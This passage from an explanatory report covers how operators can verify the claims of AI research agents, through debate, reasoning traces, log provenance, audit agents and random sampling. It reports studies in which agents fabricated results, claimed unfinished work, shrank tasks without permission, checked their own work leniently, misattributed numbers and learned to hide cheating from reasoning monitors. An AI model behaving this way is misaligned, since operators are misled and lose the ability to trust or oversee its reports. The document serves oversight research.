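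The latest results suggest that the choice of judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that required specialist knowledge. Debate made human judges more accurate, and those with less confidence gained more. When weaker AI models were the judges, the effects ranged from significant improvements to declines, and most settings showed no comparable gain. An operator who has a weaker model judge the debates to save time therefore has less evidence to support that choice than one who judges them herself.

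Human judges bring prior beliefs and biases to a debate, and a capable system could learn to exploit these instead of arguing for the truth. Researchers call this judge hacking. *The Oversight Game* cites research in which weaker models could supervise stronger ones only when the gap in ability was not too large.

Debate cannot bring out an objection that neither debater can produce. If both debaters come from the same model, and that model has not learned about the disordered form of a compound, neither will mention it. They may also rely on the same data. If the robot put the wrong powder in vial 14, the two systems could argue well about the resulting pattern without detecting that it came from the wrong sample.

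### An agent's account of its own reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator may mistake this text for a second opinion even though the same model produced both. If the model misread a diffraction pattern, its reasoning will probably contain the same error, along with a clear argument that the reading is correct.

A model's written reasoning may also be plausible but omit the main reason for its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. They could tell that a model had used a hint when it changed its answer to match. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may behave differently.

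If an agent writes in its reasoning that it could not find the expected peak and will report success anyway, the operator should reject the report. She learns much less when there is no such admission. Suppose admissions revealed two of the eight false successes. Removing those two would raise the predictive value only from 70% to 76%, and the reasoning in the other six reports would look fine.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful as evidence. In a 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that another model could often catch an agent cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. When they trained the agent to avoid reasoning that mentioned cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning that a model's written reasoning had become a poorer guide to whether it was misbehaving.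 An operator who found one agent's reasoning reliable would need to test it again in a newer agent.

She can still use the reasoning to decide what to check. If the agent writes that sample 14 has a peak near 21 degrees, she can look for the peak in the raw pattern. If it is there, she can have the powder measured again on an instrument the agent does not control.

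## What AI research agents misreport

Many AI research agents do experiments that consist of running a computer program, so the operator has no physical sample to measure again. These agents choose an experiment, write the code, run it and write a paper about the results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a system built on a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage.

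### From a task to a paper

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe a system that imitates a new research student. It starts from a published paper and its code, and works in stages:

1. A language model lists the paper's limitations, proposes an improvement and searches the literature for similar ideas.
2. A coding agent writes a program to test the idea. Separate software runs the program and counts it as working if it produces a file of results.
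3. The agent revises the method for up to 50 rounds, until it scores better than the original.
4. The agent carries out ablation studies, which remove parts of the method to see how much each one contributes.
5. A writing agent drafts the paper, reviews it and corrects it.

Each execution of a program is called a run, and the program usually records what happened in a log. The operator receives the paper and perhaps the code and logs.

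A research agent can influence all the evidence about its experiment, because it decides which runs to make, what they log and which of them the paper mentions. The operators at Three Mile Island were misled by a lamp, but the lamp had no effect on the temperature of the drain pipe, which they could still read. If an agent misunderstands a method, its code and its description of the code may agree because both contain the same mistake. It may also describe the experiment it planned when its code does something simpler, and a reader could not tell from the paper alone.

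Access to the code is often not enough to reproduce a run. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that the code was released for 83% of them, but the necessary random seeds or execution records were released for only 38%.

### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether agents' papers match their experiments. The team recruited ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers that nobody had yet published. This produced 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, all of which an agent can tackle in code. One is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. About half of the problems had no single score to improve, so the agent had to decide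 what experiment would answer the question.

Nine agents attempted every problem, which produced 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and internet access. It had no time limit, and the researchers restarted it up to five times if it stopped before finishing. They also told it in advance what a successful paper needed, including that every number had to trace to a log entry.

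A paper had to meet three conditions:

- **Integrity:** it contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims.
- **Completeness:** the agent has supplied everything needed to grade the work.
- **Sufficiency:** the work reaches the standard that the scientist set.

The researchers turned these conditions into lists of specific questions for each problem, and the scientists corrected the drafts. An AI model, GPT-6 Astra, then answered every question four times for each paper. A paper passed a question if at least three of the four answers were favourable, and it met a condition only if it passed every question for that condition.

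None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, passed on both integrity and completeness, but it fell short of the scientist's standard.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers passing all integrity items, out of 15 | Papers passing at least 90% of them | Completeness and sufficiency items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 | 13 | 84% |
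| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 | 9 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 | 9 | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 0 | 0 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 0 | 0 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 0 | 0 | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 0 | 0 | 44% |

The strict pass rule turns moderate differences between agents into very large ones. Suppose a problem has 14 integrity items and an agent's errors on them are independent. If the agent passes each item 98% of the time, 75% of its papers would pass. At 90% per item, 23% would pass, and at 65%, only 0.2%. But the strict rule does not explain why six agents scored zero, because none of their papers passed even 90% of the items.

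A single failed item may be a false headline result or a minor setting that differs between the paper and the code, so this rule doesn't justify Lee and colleagues' description of all 114 papers as "not honest". The completeness condition also covers paperwork. The judge found the required files or records inadequate in 128 papers, for example because the agent had not saved a dated plan before running its tests. Still, 83 papers missed the scientific targets themselves.

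### The judging model's own papers

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the best results. Evidence on shared errors between models suggests that a model may overlook its own mistakes when it grades its work.

Lee and colleagues compared the judge with human experts. They gave scientists anonymous papers and asked whether each one had achieved its goal, what its main weaknesses were, and how it compared with the scientist's own work. The judge agreed with all 41 criticisms about the goal and with about 80% of the weaknesses that its questions covered. However, the papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison could not show whether the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was lenient towards its own papers.

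The comparison also counted only criticisms, so a judge that failed every paper on every item would have agreed with all of them. The result is therefore better evidence that the judge detected real faults than that it avoided reporting false ones. None of the three questions required the scientists to compare a paper's numbers with its logs, so the figure of 114 depends mainly on the judge.

The judge was fairly consistent. In a separate check, all four of its integrity verdicts agreed on 86.5% of 52 papers, compared with 69.2% when Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge. But all four verdicts can contain the same mistake, so GPT-6 Astra's lead over the other agents is less certain than the finding that most of their papers contained faults.

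### What the judge found

The judge's findings on the 114 papers fall into seven overlapping categories:

| Fault | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used test data while developing its method | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
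| The paper misreports the results of the method used for comparison | 15 |
| The code contains fixed results that the paper presents as computed | 2 |

These categories show where the judge found a discrepancy, but not always how it arose. A number that contradicts the log may be an invention, a leftover from an earlier run, or a real result attached to the wrong experiment, which is the subject of *Beyond fabrication* (2026). An operator also needs to know what went wrong in the research. The main possibilities are invented results, work claimed but not done, selective reporting, and conclusions that the data do not support.

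### Invented results

A result is invented if no experiment produced it. The clearest evidence of invented results comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops. It used ten of them to test whether Claude Code, a coding agent then running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could carry out complete experiments. In eight of the ten, the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of an actual experiment.

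The researchers looked through the agent's records to find out why. The agent had often run into a software error or a missing component and then made up plausible results instead of reporting the failure, even when its instructions explicitly forbade this. The widely repeated figure of 80% comes from these ten tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Human reviewers caught some of the invented results by reading only the papers. One noticed a reported score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should have scored close to 0.5. An AI judge with access to the code found more, because an invented result that looks reasonable can't be detected from the text alone.

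Jr. AI Scientist has some protection against this in its experiments, because the coding agent can write programs but cannot run them. Separate software runs them, so a results file at least comes from a program that ran. The writing stage had no such protection, and the writing agent invented ablation studies in response to reviewers' requests. A language model can describe an experiment that never happened as easily as one that did. Miyai and colleagues list hard-to-detect fabricated descriptions among the risks they found. An automated reviewer nevertheless gave the system's papers a score of 5.75, compared with 3.30 or less for earlier systems.

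In the overnight laboratory, an agent that added three invented successes to the list of 27 would lower the list's predictive value from 70% to 63%. Anyone who tried to repeat those three analyses would immediately find that there was no data to analyse.

### Work claimed but not done

A paper can report only real results and still misdescribe the work that produced them. Chen and colleagues checked ten papers from each of two systems and found that more than half of each system's papers described methods the code did not contain. One paper, for example, claimed to use reinforcement learning when its code did not.

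*Into the Unknown* describes how an early mistake led to a false report that every planned experiment had finished. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four versions of a method at each of two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included those versions at only one setting. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, using the list of experiments from the first. This program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. It did not detect the four missing runs because they had never been on the list.

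The second program looked like an independent check but had the same source of error as the first. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found similarly lenient self-checking in 58. In 21, the agent had reduced the scope of the work without permission, by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. A smaller study can still be sound, but the paper is false if it still describes the larger one.

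False claims of this kind are especially harmful when they concern checks. Suppose the laboratory's agent falsely reports that it remeasured and confirmed all 27 successes. The predictive value is still 70%, but the operator has lost her main reason to remeasure them herself.

### Selective reporting

An agent can also mislead by leaving out accurate results. Jr. AI Scientist revises a method for up to 50 rounds, until the revised version beats the original. If the revisions were no better than the original, and each round had an independent 5% chance of looking clearly better, the chance of at least one apparent improvement in 50 rounds would be 92%. In practice the rounds build on each other, and some improvements are real. But a reader who sees only the winning round cannot tell whether the method is better or the result was due to chance.

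The overnight laboratory's list would become less reliable in the same way if the agent analysed each sample three times with slightly different settings and recorded a success whenever any analysis found one. If the errors were independent, the list would include nearly all of the 20 true successes, but also about 22 false ones. Its predictive value would fall from 70% to 48%, even though each recorded success would match a real analysis in the logs.

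If the agent disclosed that it had made three attempts, the operator could correct for this by asking for all three results. But Ding and colleagues found less evidence of how the systems they examined selected their results than of whether they had completed their tasks. This finding is less certain than their figures on released code, because the people who classified the systems agreed less often about selection.

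Developers can also submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances, which hides how often the system fails. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, raise this objection to using peer review as a test of research agents.

Experiments by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents do not always favour impressive results. The agents tested their own ideas, concluded that they were wrong, and reported these negative findings. Anthropic's automated researchers, by contrast, sometimes reran a model to try to get a better score. Their task was to improve a score, while Kirgis and colleagues had set an open question. That may explain the difference, but nobody has tested it directly.

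### Conclusions that the data do not support

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing credits. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. They could judge the work in unusual detail because they had spent months on the same questions.

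The agents did all the programming without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them scores of two and one out of six. They found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets they had selected by hand or generated artificially. When an idea failed, they presented the failure as a substantial finding.

A small test can easily miss a real effect. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right, and a test has only a 30% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a negative result lowers the chance that the idea is right only from 50% to 42%. An agent that reports this result accurately but concludes that the idea is wrong has misinterpreted its data.

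The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the researchers later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats, even though the problems called for better experiments. The researchers knew they were reading AI-written papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. But when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same weaknesses.

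Unsupported conclusions can be much harder to spot when the calculation looks routine. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated analysis that subtracted a reconstruction of past climate from a model's simulation of the future and interpreted the difference as climate change. Part of the difference came from the model's bias. If a model runs one degree too warm, this method counts that degree as climate change. Both datasets were correct, and the mistake was found only because someone reviewed the analysis.

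*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sorts agents' mistakes into 45 patterns and lists overclaiming separately from omitting a study's limitations. The distinction is useful because an operator may notice an overclaim by comparing the conclusion with the results, but she needs to know the subject to notice a limitation that the agent's paper never mentions.

### Whether misreporting requires an intention to deceive

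Deception in the ordinary sense requires saying something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. All four kinds of misreporting can happen without this, although some look less innocent than others.

An unsupported conclusion may simply result from poor reasoning. Selective reporting can follow from an instruction to continue until the score improves, and a false claim that work is finished can come from a faulty checklist. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe another agent that analysed the water balance of large river basins and omitted a correction for how much of each map square was land. Its values were within a few per cent of the right ones, and its figure looked convincing. The agent had the information it needed, and its program had located a related variable, but nothing required it to apply the correction.

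Invented results are the hardest kind of misreporting to explain as an accident, but they could be one. Programmers often use made-up data to check that a program runs. In MLR-Bench, a coding agent ran the experiments and passed its output to a second model, which wrote the paper. If the records did not make it obvious that the data was invented, the second model could have presented it as real by mistake.

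The coding agent may have invented results without aiming to mislead a reader, though its disregard for the ban on made-up results looks worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that it had learned to prefer work that appears complete and free of errors, which could lead it to make up results. Ignoring an instruction is also weak evidence of deceit. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ignored explicit limits on the length of their papers, which only made the papers unfit to submit.

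An agent's intention matters to an operator mainly because it affects which evidence survives. A careless agent is likely to leave a log that contradicts its paper, while one that meant to deceive the operator would have a reason to change the log too. In 85 of the 135 papers, the numbers contradicted the agent's own records, which suggests that those agents were not trying carefully to hide the discrepancies. But the judge could only find contradictions that remained, so its findings cannot show how often an agent made its paper and records agree on something false.

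### Whether newer models misreport less

On the same 15 problems, the newest models generally did better. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity condition on six papers, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, passed on 11. Among Anthropic's Opus models, version 4.8 passed 65% of the integrity items, version 5 passed 60%, and version 5.5 passed 90%.

With 15 papers per agent, differences in the number that passed are uncertain. Even an agent with no passes could have a true pass rate of up to 18%. The shares of individual items are more informative, and the gap between the top three agents and the other six is unlikely to be due to chance. The models may not account for the whole gap, however, because most of them ran in software from their own developers.

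Comparisons across years are much weaker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten tasks in 2025, while the judge in *Into the Unknown* found fixed results presented as computed in two of 135 papers. The gap might mean that crude invention has become rare, but it might also reflect the studies' different tasks, definitions and judges. Some of the 85 papers whose numbers contradicted the records may also contain inventions.

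The agents in *Into the Unknown* also had the integrity rules before they started. An agent without those rules might misreport more, and an agent that behaves better when it recognises a test might misreport more in ordinary work.

Finally, a better score may mean fewer faults or faults that are harder to find. The judge failed four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers. If it detected only half of the faulty ones, eight would actually be faulty. Lee and colleagues could narrow that range by having people check some of the 11 passing papers against their logs.

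## Tracing a report to its record and checking a sample

Checking a paper against its logs is useful only if the logs are complete and the agent could not have edited them to match. Provenance is the recorded path from a reported result back to the run, data and code that produced it. With good provenance, the operator can trace a result in minutes without repeating the experiment.

### What the record must contain

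*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes testing a laboratory's records by picking one sample and following it through every operation. At each step, a reader should be able to tell whether a machine only acknowledged a command, whether something confirmed the physical action, or whether the outcome is unresolved. The lamp at Three Mile Island would fail this test because it showed only the command.

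For sample 14, the operator would need roughly the following:

| Part of the record | What she can check with it |
|---|---|
| Identity of the sample and of the powders that went into it | Whether the diffraction pattern came from this vial |
| Versions of the recipe, the analysis code and the devices | Whether something changed between one night and the next |
| Settings, calibration and random seeds | Whether the same analysis gives the same answer again |
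| Measured conditions as well as requested ones | Whether the furnace actually reached 900°C |
| Raw output from the detector | Whether another program or a crystallographer would name the same compound |
| Every run, including failed and discarded ones | How many attempts came before the reported success |

A program generates its random choices from a number called a random seed. Two runs of the same code with different seeds can give different results, so someone who has the code but not the seed may be unable to reproduce a reported number even if it is genuine.

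A record should include discarded runs because the remaining runs don't show whether any were left out. If the laboratory's agent analysed each sample three times and kept any successful result, a complete record would show 300 analyses for 100 samples. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) recommends that autonomous instruments record failed actions, complete timing, the reasons for each decision, and which person or program was in control.

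In *La Agente Óptima*, the chemistry robot's software already records some of this. When it concludes that an experiment has died, it saves the type of fault and the error message, which would otherwise be lost. The software cannot detect which vials are on the robot's deck, so a named person has to certify them. That person can still make a mistake, but the operator knows whom to ask.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

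An agent that can edit its log can make the log agree with its paper. Even without dishonesty, a program that tidies up old files could overwrite the run that a reported number came from. The simplest protection is to have the instruments write directly to storage that the agent can read but not change.

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that links every event in a laboratory to the events that caused it. The record includes the sensor readings with their units and calibration, the exact command, the device's reply and any decision by the safety software. A device can reply that it has accepted a command, completed it or failed, so the operator would not mistake a queued command for a finished one.

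Zhang and colleagues' existing software adds entries to its log without overwriting old ones. They acknowledge that someone with administrator privileges could still change the log, and they call for stricter access controls and tamper-evident storage.

Tamper-evident storage usually relies on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next one. An operator who copies the latest hash into a notebook every morning can detect any later change to the earlier entries, but she cannot tell whether an entry was true when the apparatus wrote it.

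Zhang and colleagues have built the basic control and logging software, but they have not yet tested the full framework and report no experimental results. Their list of what to record is useful, but there is no evidence yet of how many errors it would expose.

### How much developers disclose

Outsiders rarely get records this complete for AI research agents. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with seeds or execution records. Only 38% had any reported method for checking that their findings were new.

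These figures come from a small sample and cover only what developers made public. A company may keep good records for its own staff, but an outside operator cannot use them. Technical difficulty is probably not the main obstacle. Ding and colleagues point out that the robot scientists of the 2000s, which ran experiments in yeast genetics, already recorded their hypotheses and the origin of their results in machine-readable form.

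### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Into the Unknown*, the test in which nine agents wrote 135 papers, is an exception because its organisers released the agents' complete working files. In *Beyond fabrication*, Mosab Alfaqeeh and colleagues used them to trace individual numbers. They took 256 numbers from 18 papers and looked for the source of each one. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

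| What the agent's files contained | Results |
|---|---|
| This value, for the quantity that the paper described | 158 |
| This value, but only for a different experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| No source for the value | 6 |

The 47 results in the second row are misattributions, meaning real numbers reported in the wrong place. They make up 89% of the 53 unsupported results, or 81% after the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the sample.

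One paper reported that a method increased the number of operations in a quantum circuit by a factor of 1.57. In the agent's files, 1.57 was the number of seconds a step had taken. Another paper reported a score of 0.9992 for the agent's own method, but the score came from the method it was supposed to beat. Other agents reported a standard deviation as an average, or the result of a single run as the average of several.

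Even the six results without a source may not be invented. Some seem to be quoted from earlier papers, and the agents may have calculated others while writing and not saved them. The study therefore suggests that poor record-keeping explains many of the contradictions between papers and logs. But a misattributed number can mislead a reader as badly as an invented one, as the score of 0.9992 shows.

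Two of the study's authors classified the numbers without seeing the output of the software they were testing. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both examined. But when one of them reclassified 20 earlier numbers, five classifications changed, all towards misattribution, so the true share of misattributed numbers may be somewhat higher.

### Why finding the number is not enough

In this study, the obvious check of searching the agent's files for a reported number missed between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them were in the files.

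A search can also find a number by coincidence. Suppose an agent's files contain 2,000 values, each equally likely to be any of 1,000 three-digit numbers. The chance that a particular number is missing from the files is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, so a search would find about 86% of numbers chosen at random. Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched for numbers they had deliberately made wrong and found a match for 88% of them.

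They therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around it in the files. The program contains no AI model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same files. It works in five steps:

1. It extracts each result from the paper with its context, which is the surrounding text or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It lists every number in the result files that the experiments produced, with its label and file name. It ignores the agent's notes and code, because a number that the agent typed there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
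3. It finds all the entries that match the reported value after rounding.
4. It scores how well the words around each matching entry fit the words around the reported value.
5. It repeats the scoring for up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

If *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* the set around the entry in the files, the score is

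score = (words in both) / √( (words in either) × (words in *C*) )

Suppose the sentence has ten relevant words, the entry has six, and four appear in both. Together they contain 12 different words, so the score is 4/√(12 × 10), or 0.37. The program certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

For example, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half a chain of particles. The files contained 0.87487 under a label that included "half chain entropy bits", so the program certified the reported figure. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result of an experiment. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a setting and scored only 0.11, so the program did not certify it.

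### What a certificate means

The program certified 85 of the 211 results, and the human reviewers had traced 78 of those 85 to the right source, so its precision was 92%, with a plausible range of 84% to 97%. But the share of results it certified was only about 23% after correcting for how the researchers had chosen the sample.

An operator who rejected every number the program did not certify would throw away more good results than bad ones. Out of 100 typical results, the program would certify 23. The researchers estimate that about 44 of the other 77 would be traceable and 33 would not. The program often misses a good result because the sentence reporting it contains several numbers, which reduces the overlap, or because an unrelated entry scores higher.

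The researchers gave the same task to an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, along with the best-matching entries from the files. It recognised 95% of the traceable results, far more than the program did, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program. When both accepted a result, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. An operator could therefore accept the results that both accept and examine the rest herself, starting with those the model rejects.

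Across 99 of the papers, the program certified an average of 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% of those from each of the other seven agents. The GPT-6 Astra figure is based on only four papers. Claude Opus 5.5 had done almost as well as GPT-5.6 Sol with the AI judge in *Into the Unknown*, yet the program certified only 14% of its numbers. The judging covered only two or three numerical claims per paper, so Claude Opus 5.5 may have reported its main results carefully and its other numbers less carefully. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because some of the uncertified numbers they looked at were traceable.

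Developers could prevent many misattributions by having software copy each number from the result file into the paper. An agent that retypes a number can take it from the wrong row, but a link to the file at least shows which row the number came from.

### A second judge

The judge in *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra, had also written some of the papers, so its verdicts needed an outside check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and questions. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Claude passed seven papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

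Each judge was highly consistent when it regraded the same paper, so having either one repeat its work would not have revealed that the two disagreed. Both found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by agents with openly available models, with Anthropic's agents in between. Claude Opus 5.5 was especially lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but there were so few papers that this could be chance.

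Nobody has worked out which judge was right about the disputed papers. The two judges also ran in different software, which may explain part of their disagreement. The ranking of the three groups therefore has more support than the finding that 114 of the 135 papers failed on integrity.

### Requiring evidence before accepting a claim

A developer can build checks into the research system instead of checking a finished paper. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, describes a system with two gates. Before a run, the agent must state which run will support its claim, which files the run will produce and which measurements it will record. Three other agents must approve this plan, and they reject placeholders. After the run, a program queries MLflow, a widely used tool for recording machine-learning experiments, to confirm that the run exists, that it finished and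 that the promised files are there. If the plan set limits for a measurement, the program also checks that the value falls within them.

Chen tried three versions of the system once each on eight small tasks:

| Version | Tasks counted as unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| No gates | 8 of 8 |
| Only the gate after the run | 2 of 8 |
| Both gates | 0 of 8 |

With both gates, the system verified seven tasks and blocked one, and the set took 26 minutes instead of 24. But the comparison is weaker than it looks because, according to Chen's description, the gate after the run rejected both unsupported claims in the middle row, so neither would have reached the operator. Adding the gate before the run prevented wasted work but did not stop any additional false claims. The version without gates also did not have to record its runs, so its complete lack of evidence is less surprising.

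An agent may create a record on one attempt and omit it on the next, so one trial per task can miss failures, contrary to Chen's argument that one trial is enough because a record either exists or does not. Even after eight trials with no failures, a failure rate of up to 31% remains plausible.

EviBound would also miss most misattributions. Its gates check that a run finished and produced the right files, but not that a number in the paper came from that run. An agent that credited its own method with a competitor's score could pass both gates.

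### Agents that audit the record

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint after every step. Each checkpoint contains the instruction, the resulting report and, where relevant, a copy of the code. Separate audit agents can search these checkpoints, rerun an analysis or find the evidence behind a claim.

To test them, the researchers took 50 claims from a report and altered 25 to make the results look better. They measured the auditor's performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that were false) and recall (the share of false claims that the auditor flagged):

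F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 out of 1 with access to the checkpoints and 0.268 with only the report. That is below the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims.

How the record was organised also mattered. In the files of another research system, Kosmos, only three of six audits noticed that a report gave a figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, because the relevant summary pointed to a different file for the true value. In the files of a coding agent, all three audits missed that a warning had been removed, which said the agent had reused the same data to choose and evaluate its model. The evidence was in the files but scattered across several experiments.

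The researchers then gave eight people an hour to find errors in a paper. The four who had an audit agent and the checkpoints found an average of 3.5 of the inserted errors each. The four who had only the paper and the code found one error between them. Eight people are too few to show how large the benefit would usually be.

One audit caught a fault that Queen and colleagues had not planted. The research agent had downloaded test data that it was supposed to avoid, and the auditor traced the download to a particular round. The researchers went back to the checkpoint from after the fifth round, blocked access to the data and continued from there. If they had had only a final report, they might have had to discard the whole project.

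In both experiments, the inserted errors made the paper disagree with the record. The results therefore show that auditors can find such disagreements, not that they can tell whether the research is right.

### How many reports to check

The operator of the overnight laboratory needs a new measurement to learn whether a powder contains the reported compound. If she cannot remeasure all 27 reported successes, she can remeasure a random sample.

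Suppose she checks five. Eight of the 27 reports are false and 19 are true, so the chance that all five are true is

19/27 × 18/26 × 17/25 × 16/24 × 15/23 = 0.14

She therefore has an 86% chance of finding at least one false report. In general, if *D* of *N* reports are false and she checks *n*, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For her list of 27, this gives:

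| False reports on the list | 5 checked | 8 checked | 13 checked | 20 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86% | 97% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 4 | 58% | 78% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 34% | 51% | 74% | 94% |
| 1 | 19% | 30% | 48% | 74% |

A small sample will probably show that a list has many errors, but it can easily miss a rare one. If only one of 27 reports is false, the operator has to check 26 of them to have at least a 95% chance of finding it.

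Sampling also does little to clean up the list. Among eight reports chosen at random, she would find 2.4 false ones on average, and removing them would raise the predictive value only from 70% to 77%. The sample is mainly useful for deciding whether the rest of the list needs checking. If all eight were true, she could practically rule out eight or more false reports among the rest, but as many as seven of the 19 unchecked reports could still be false.

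These calculations assume that the check always detects a false report. If her second instrument detected only half of the false reports, checking eight reports would have a 74% chance of finding at least one, instead of 97%. She also has to choose the sample at random, and only after the reports are final. She can check suspicious reports too, but she should count them separately, because they are not representative of the list.

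The number of checks needed hardly grows with the length of the list. If a larger laboratory reported 2,700 successes and the same share were false, nine random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. A laboratory that produces far too many results for anyone to examine can therefore still find out whether a large share of them are wrong.

### Sampling in nuclear inspections

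Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency use the same reasoning to check that countries have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. A country declares how much material each of its containers holds, and the inspectors measure a random sample. They work backwards from the amount they want to be able to detect. If *β* is the chance they accept of missing a diversion, and *D* is the number of containers someone would have to empty, the sample they need is approximately

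*n* = (1 − *β*^(1/*D*)) × (*N* − (*D* − 1)/2)

The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kilograms each. A thief would have to empty four of them to get 8 kilograms, and the inspectors would need to measure 105 containers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four.

A careful thief might instead take a little from many containers. The inspectors would then be more likely to pick an altered container, but less likely to notice the difference when they measured it. They therefore combine quick measurements of many containers with precise measurements of a few. The operator could similarly run a quick test of elemental composition on most of her powders and send a few to a crystallographer.

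The inspectors can choose *D* because they know how much missing material would be dangerous. The operator has to decide how many false successes she can tolerate. If she plans to spend a year's budget on sample 14, she can't tolerate a false success there, so she should have that sample measured even if the random draw doesn't select it.

### Accurate records of wrong results

A result can have perfect provenance and still be scientifically wrong. The A-Lab's disputed identifications came from real X-ray patterns of real powders, so a better log would not have settled what the powders were. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say their program can show that an experiment produced a number but not that the experiment was sound.

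Queen and colleagues give an example from a study of immune cells. Their agent needed to identify paralogs, genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. It grouped genes whose names began with the same letters, so it treated all the genes beginning with "CD" as one family. But biologists use those letters to label many different cell-surface molecules, many of which have no common ancestor. The agent had recorded its method accurately, and anyone who reran the code would have got the same result. A later audit exposed the mistake, but recognising it took knowledge of biology that was not in the record.

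All eight of the operator's false successes could have flawless records. Each could be traced to the right vial, a furnace that reached the right temperature, an unaltered X-ray pattern and a known version of the software, which would return the same wrong compound every time she ran it. Tracing all 27 reports would then catch none of the false successes, and the reports' predictive value would stay at 70%.

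## Acting on a report that cannot be verified

An operator who has tested, traced and sampled her reports still has to decide what to do about the ones she has not verified. For example, she must decide whether to start the next stage of work on sample 14 without knowing whether it is the compound named on the list. The right choice depends on how likely the report is to be true and on what she stands to gain or lose.

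### How likely a report has to be

Let *G* be the gain from acting on a true report and *L* the loss from acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. If *p* is the report's predictive value, acting gains *pG* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*L*. She should act if the gain is larger, which is true when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)
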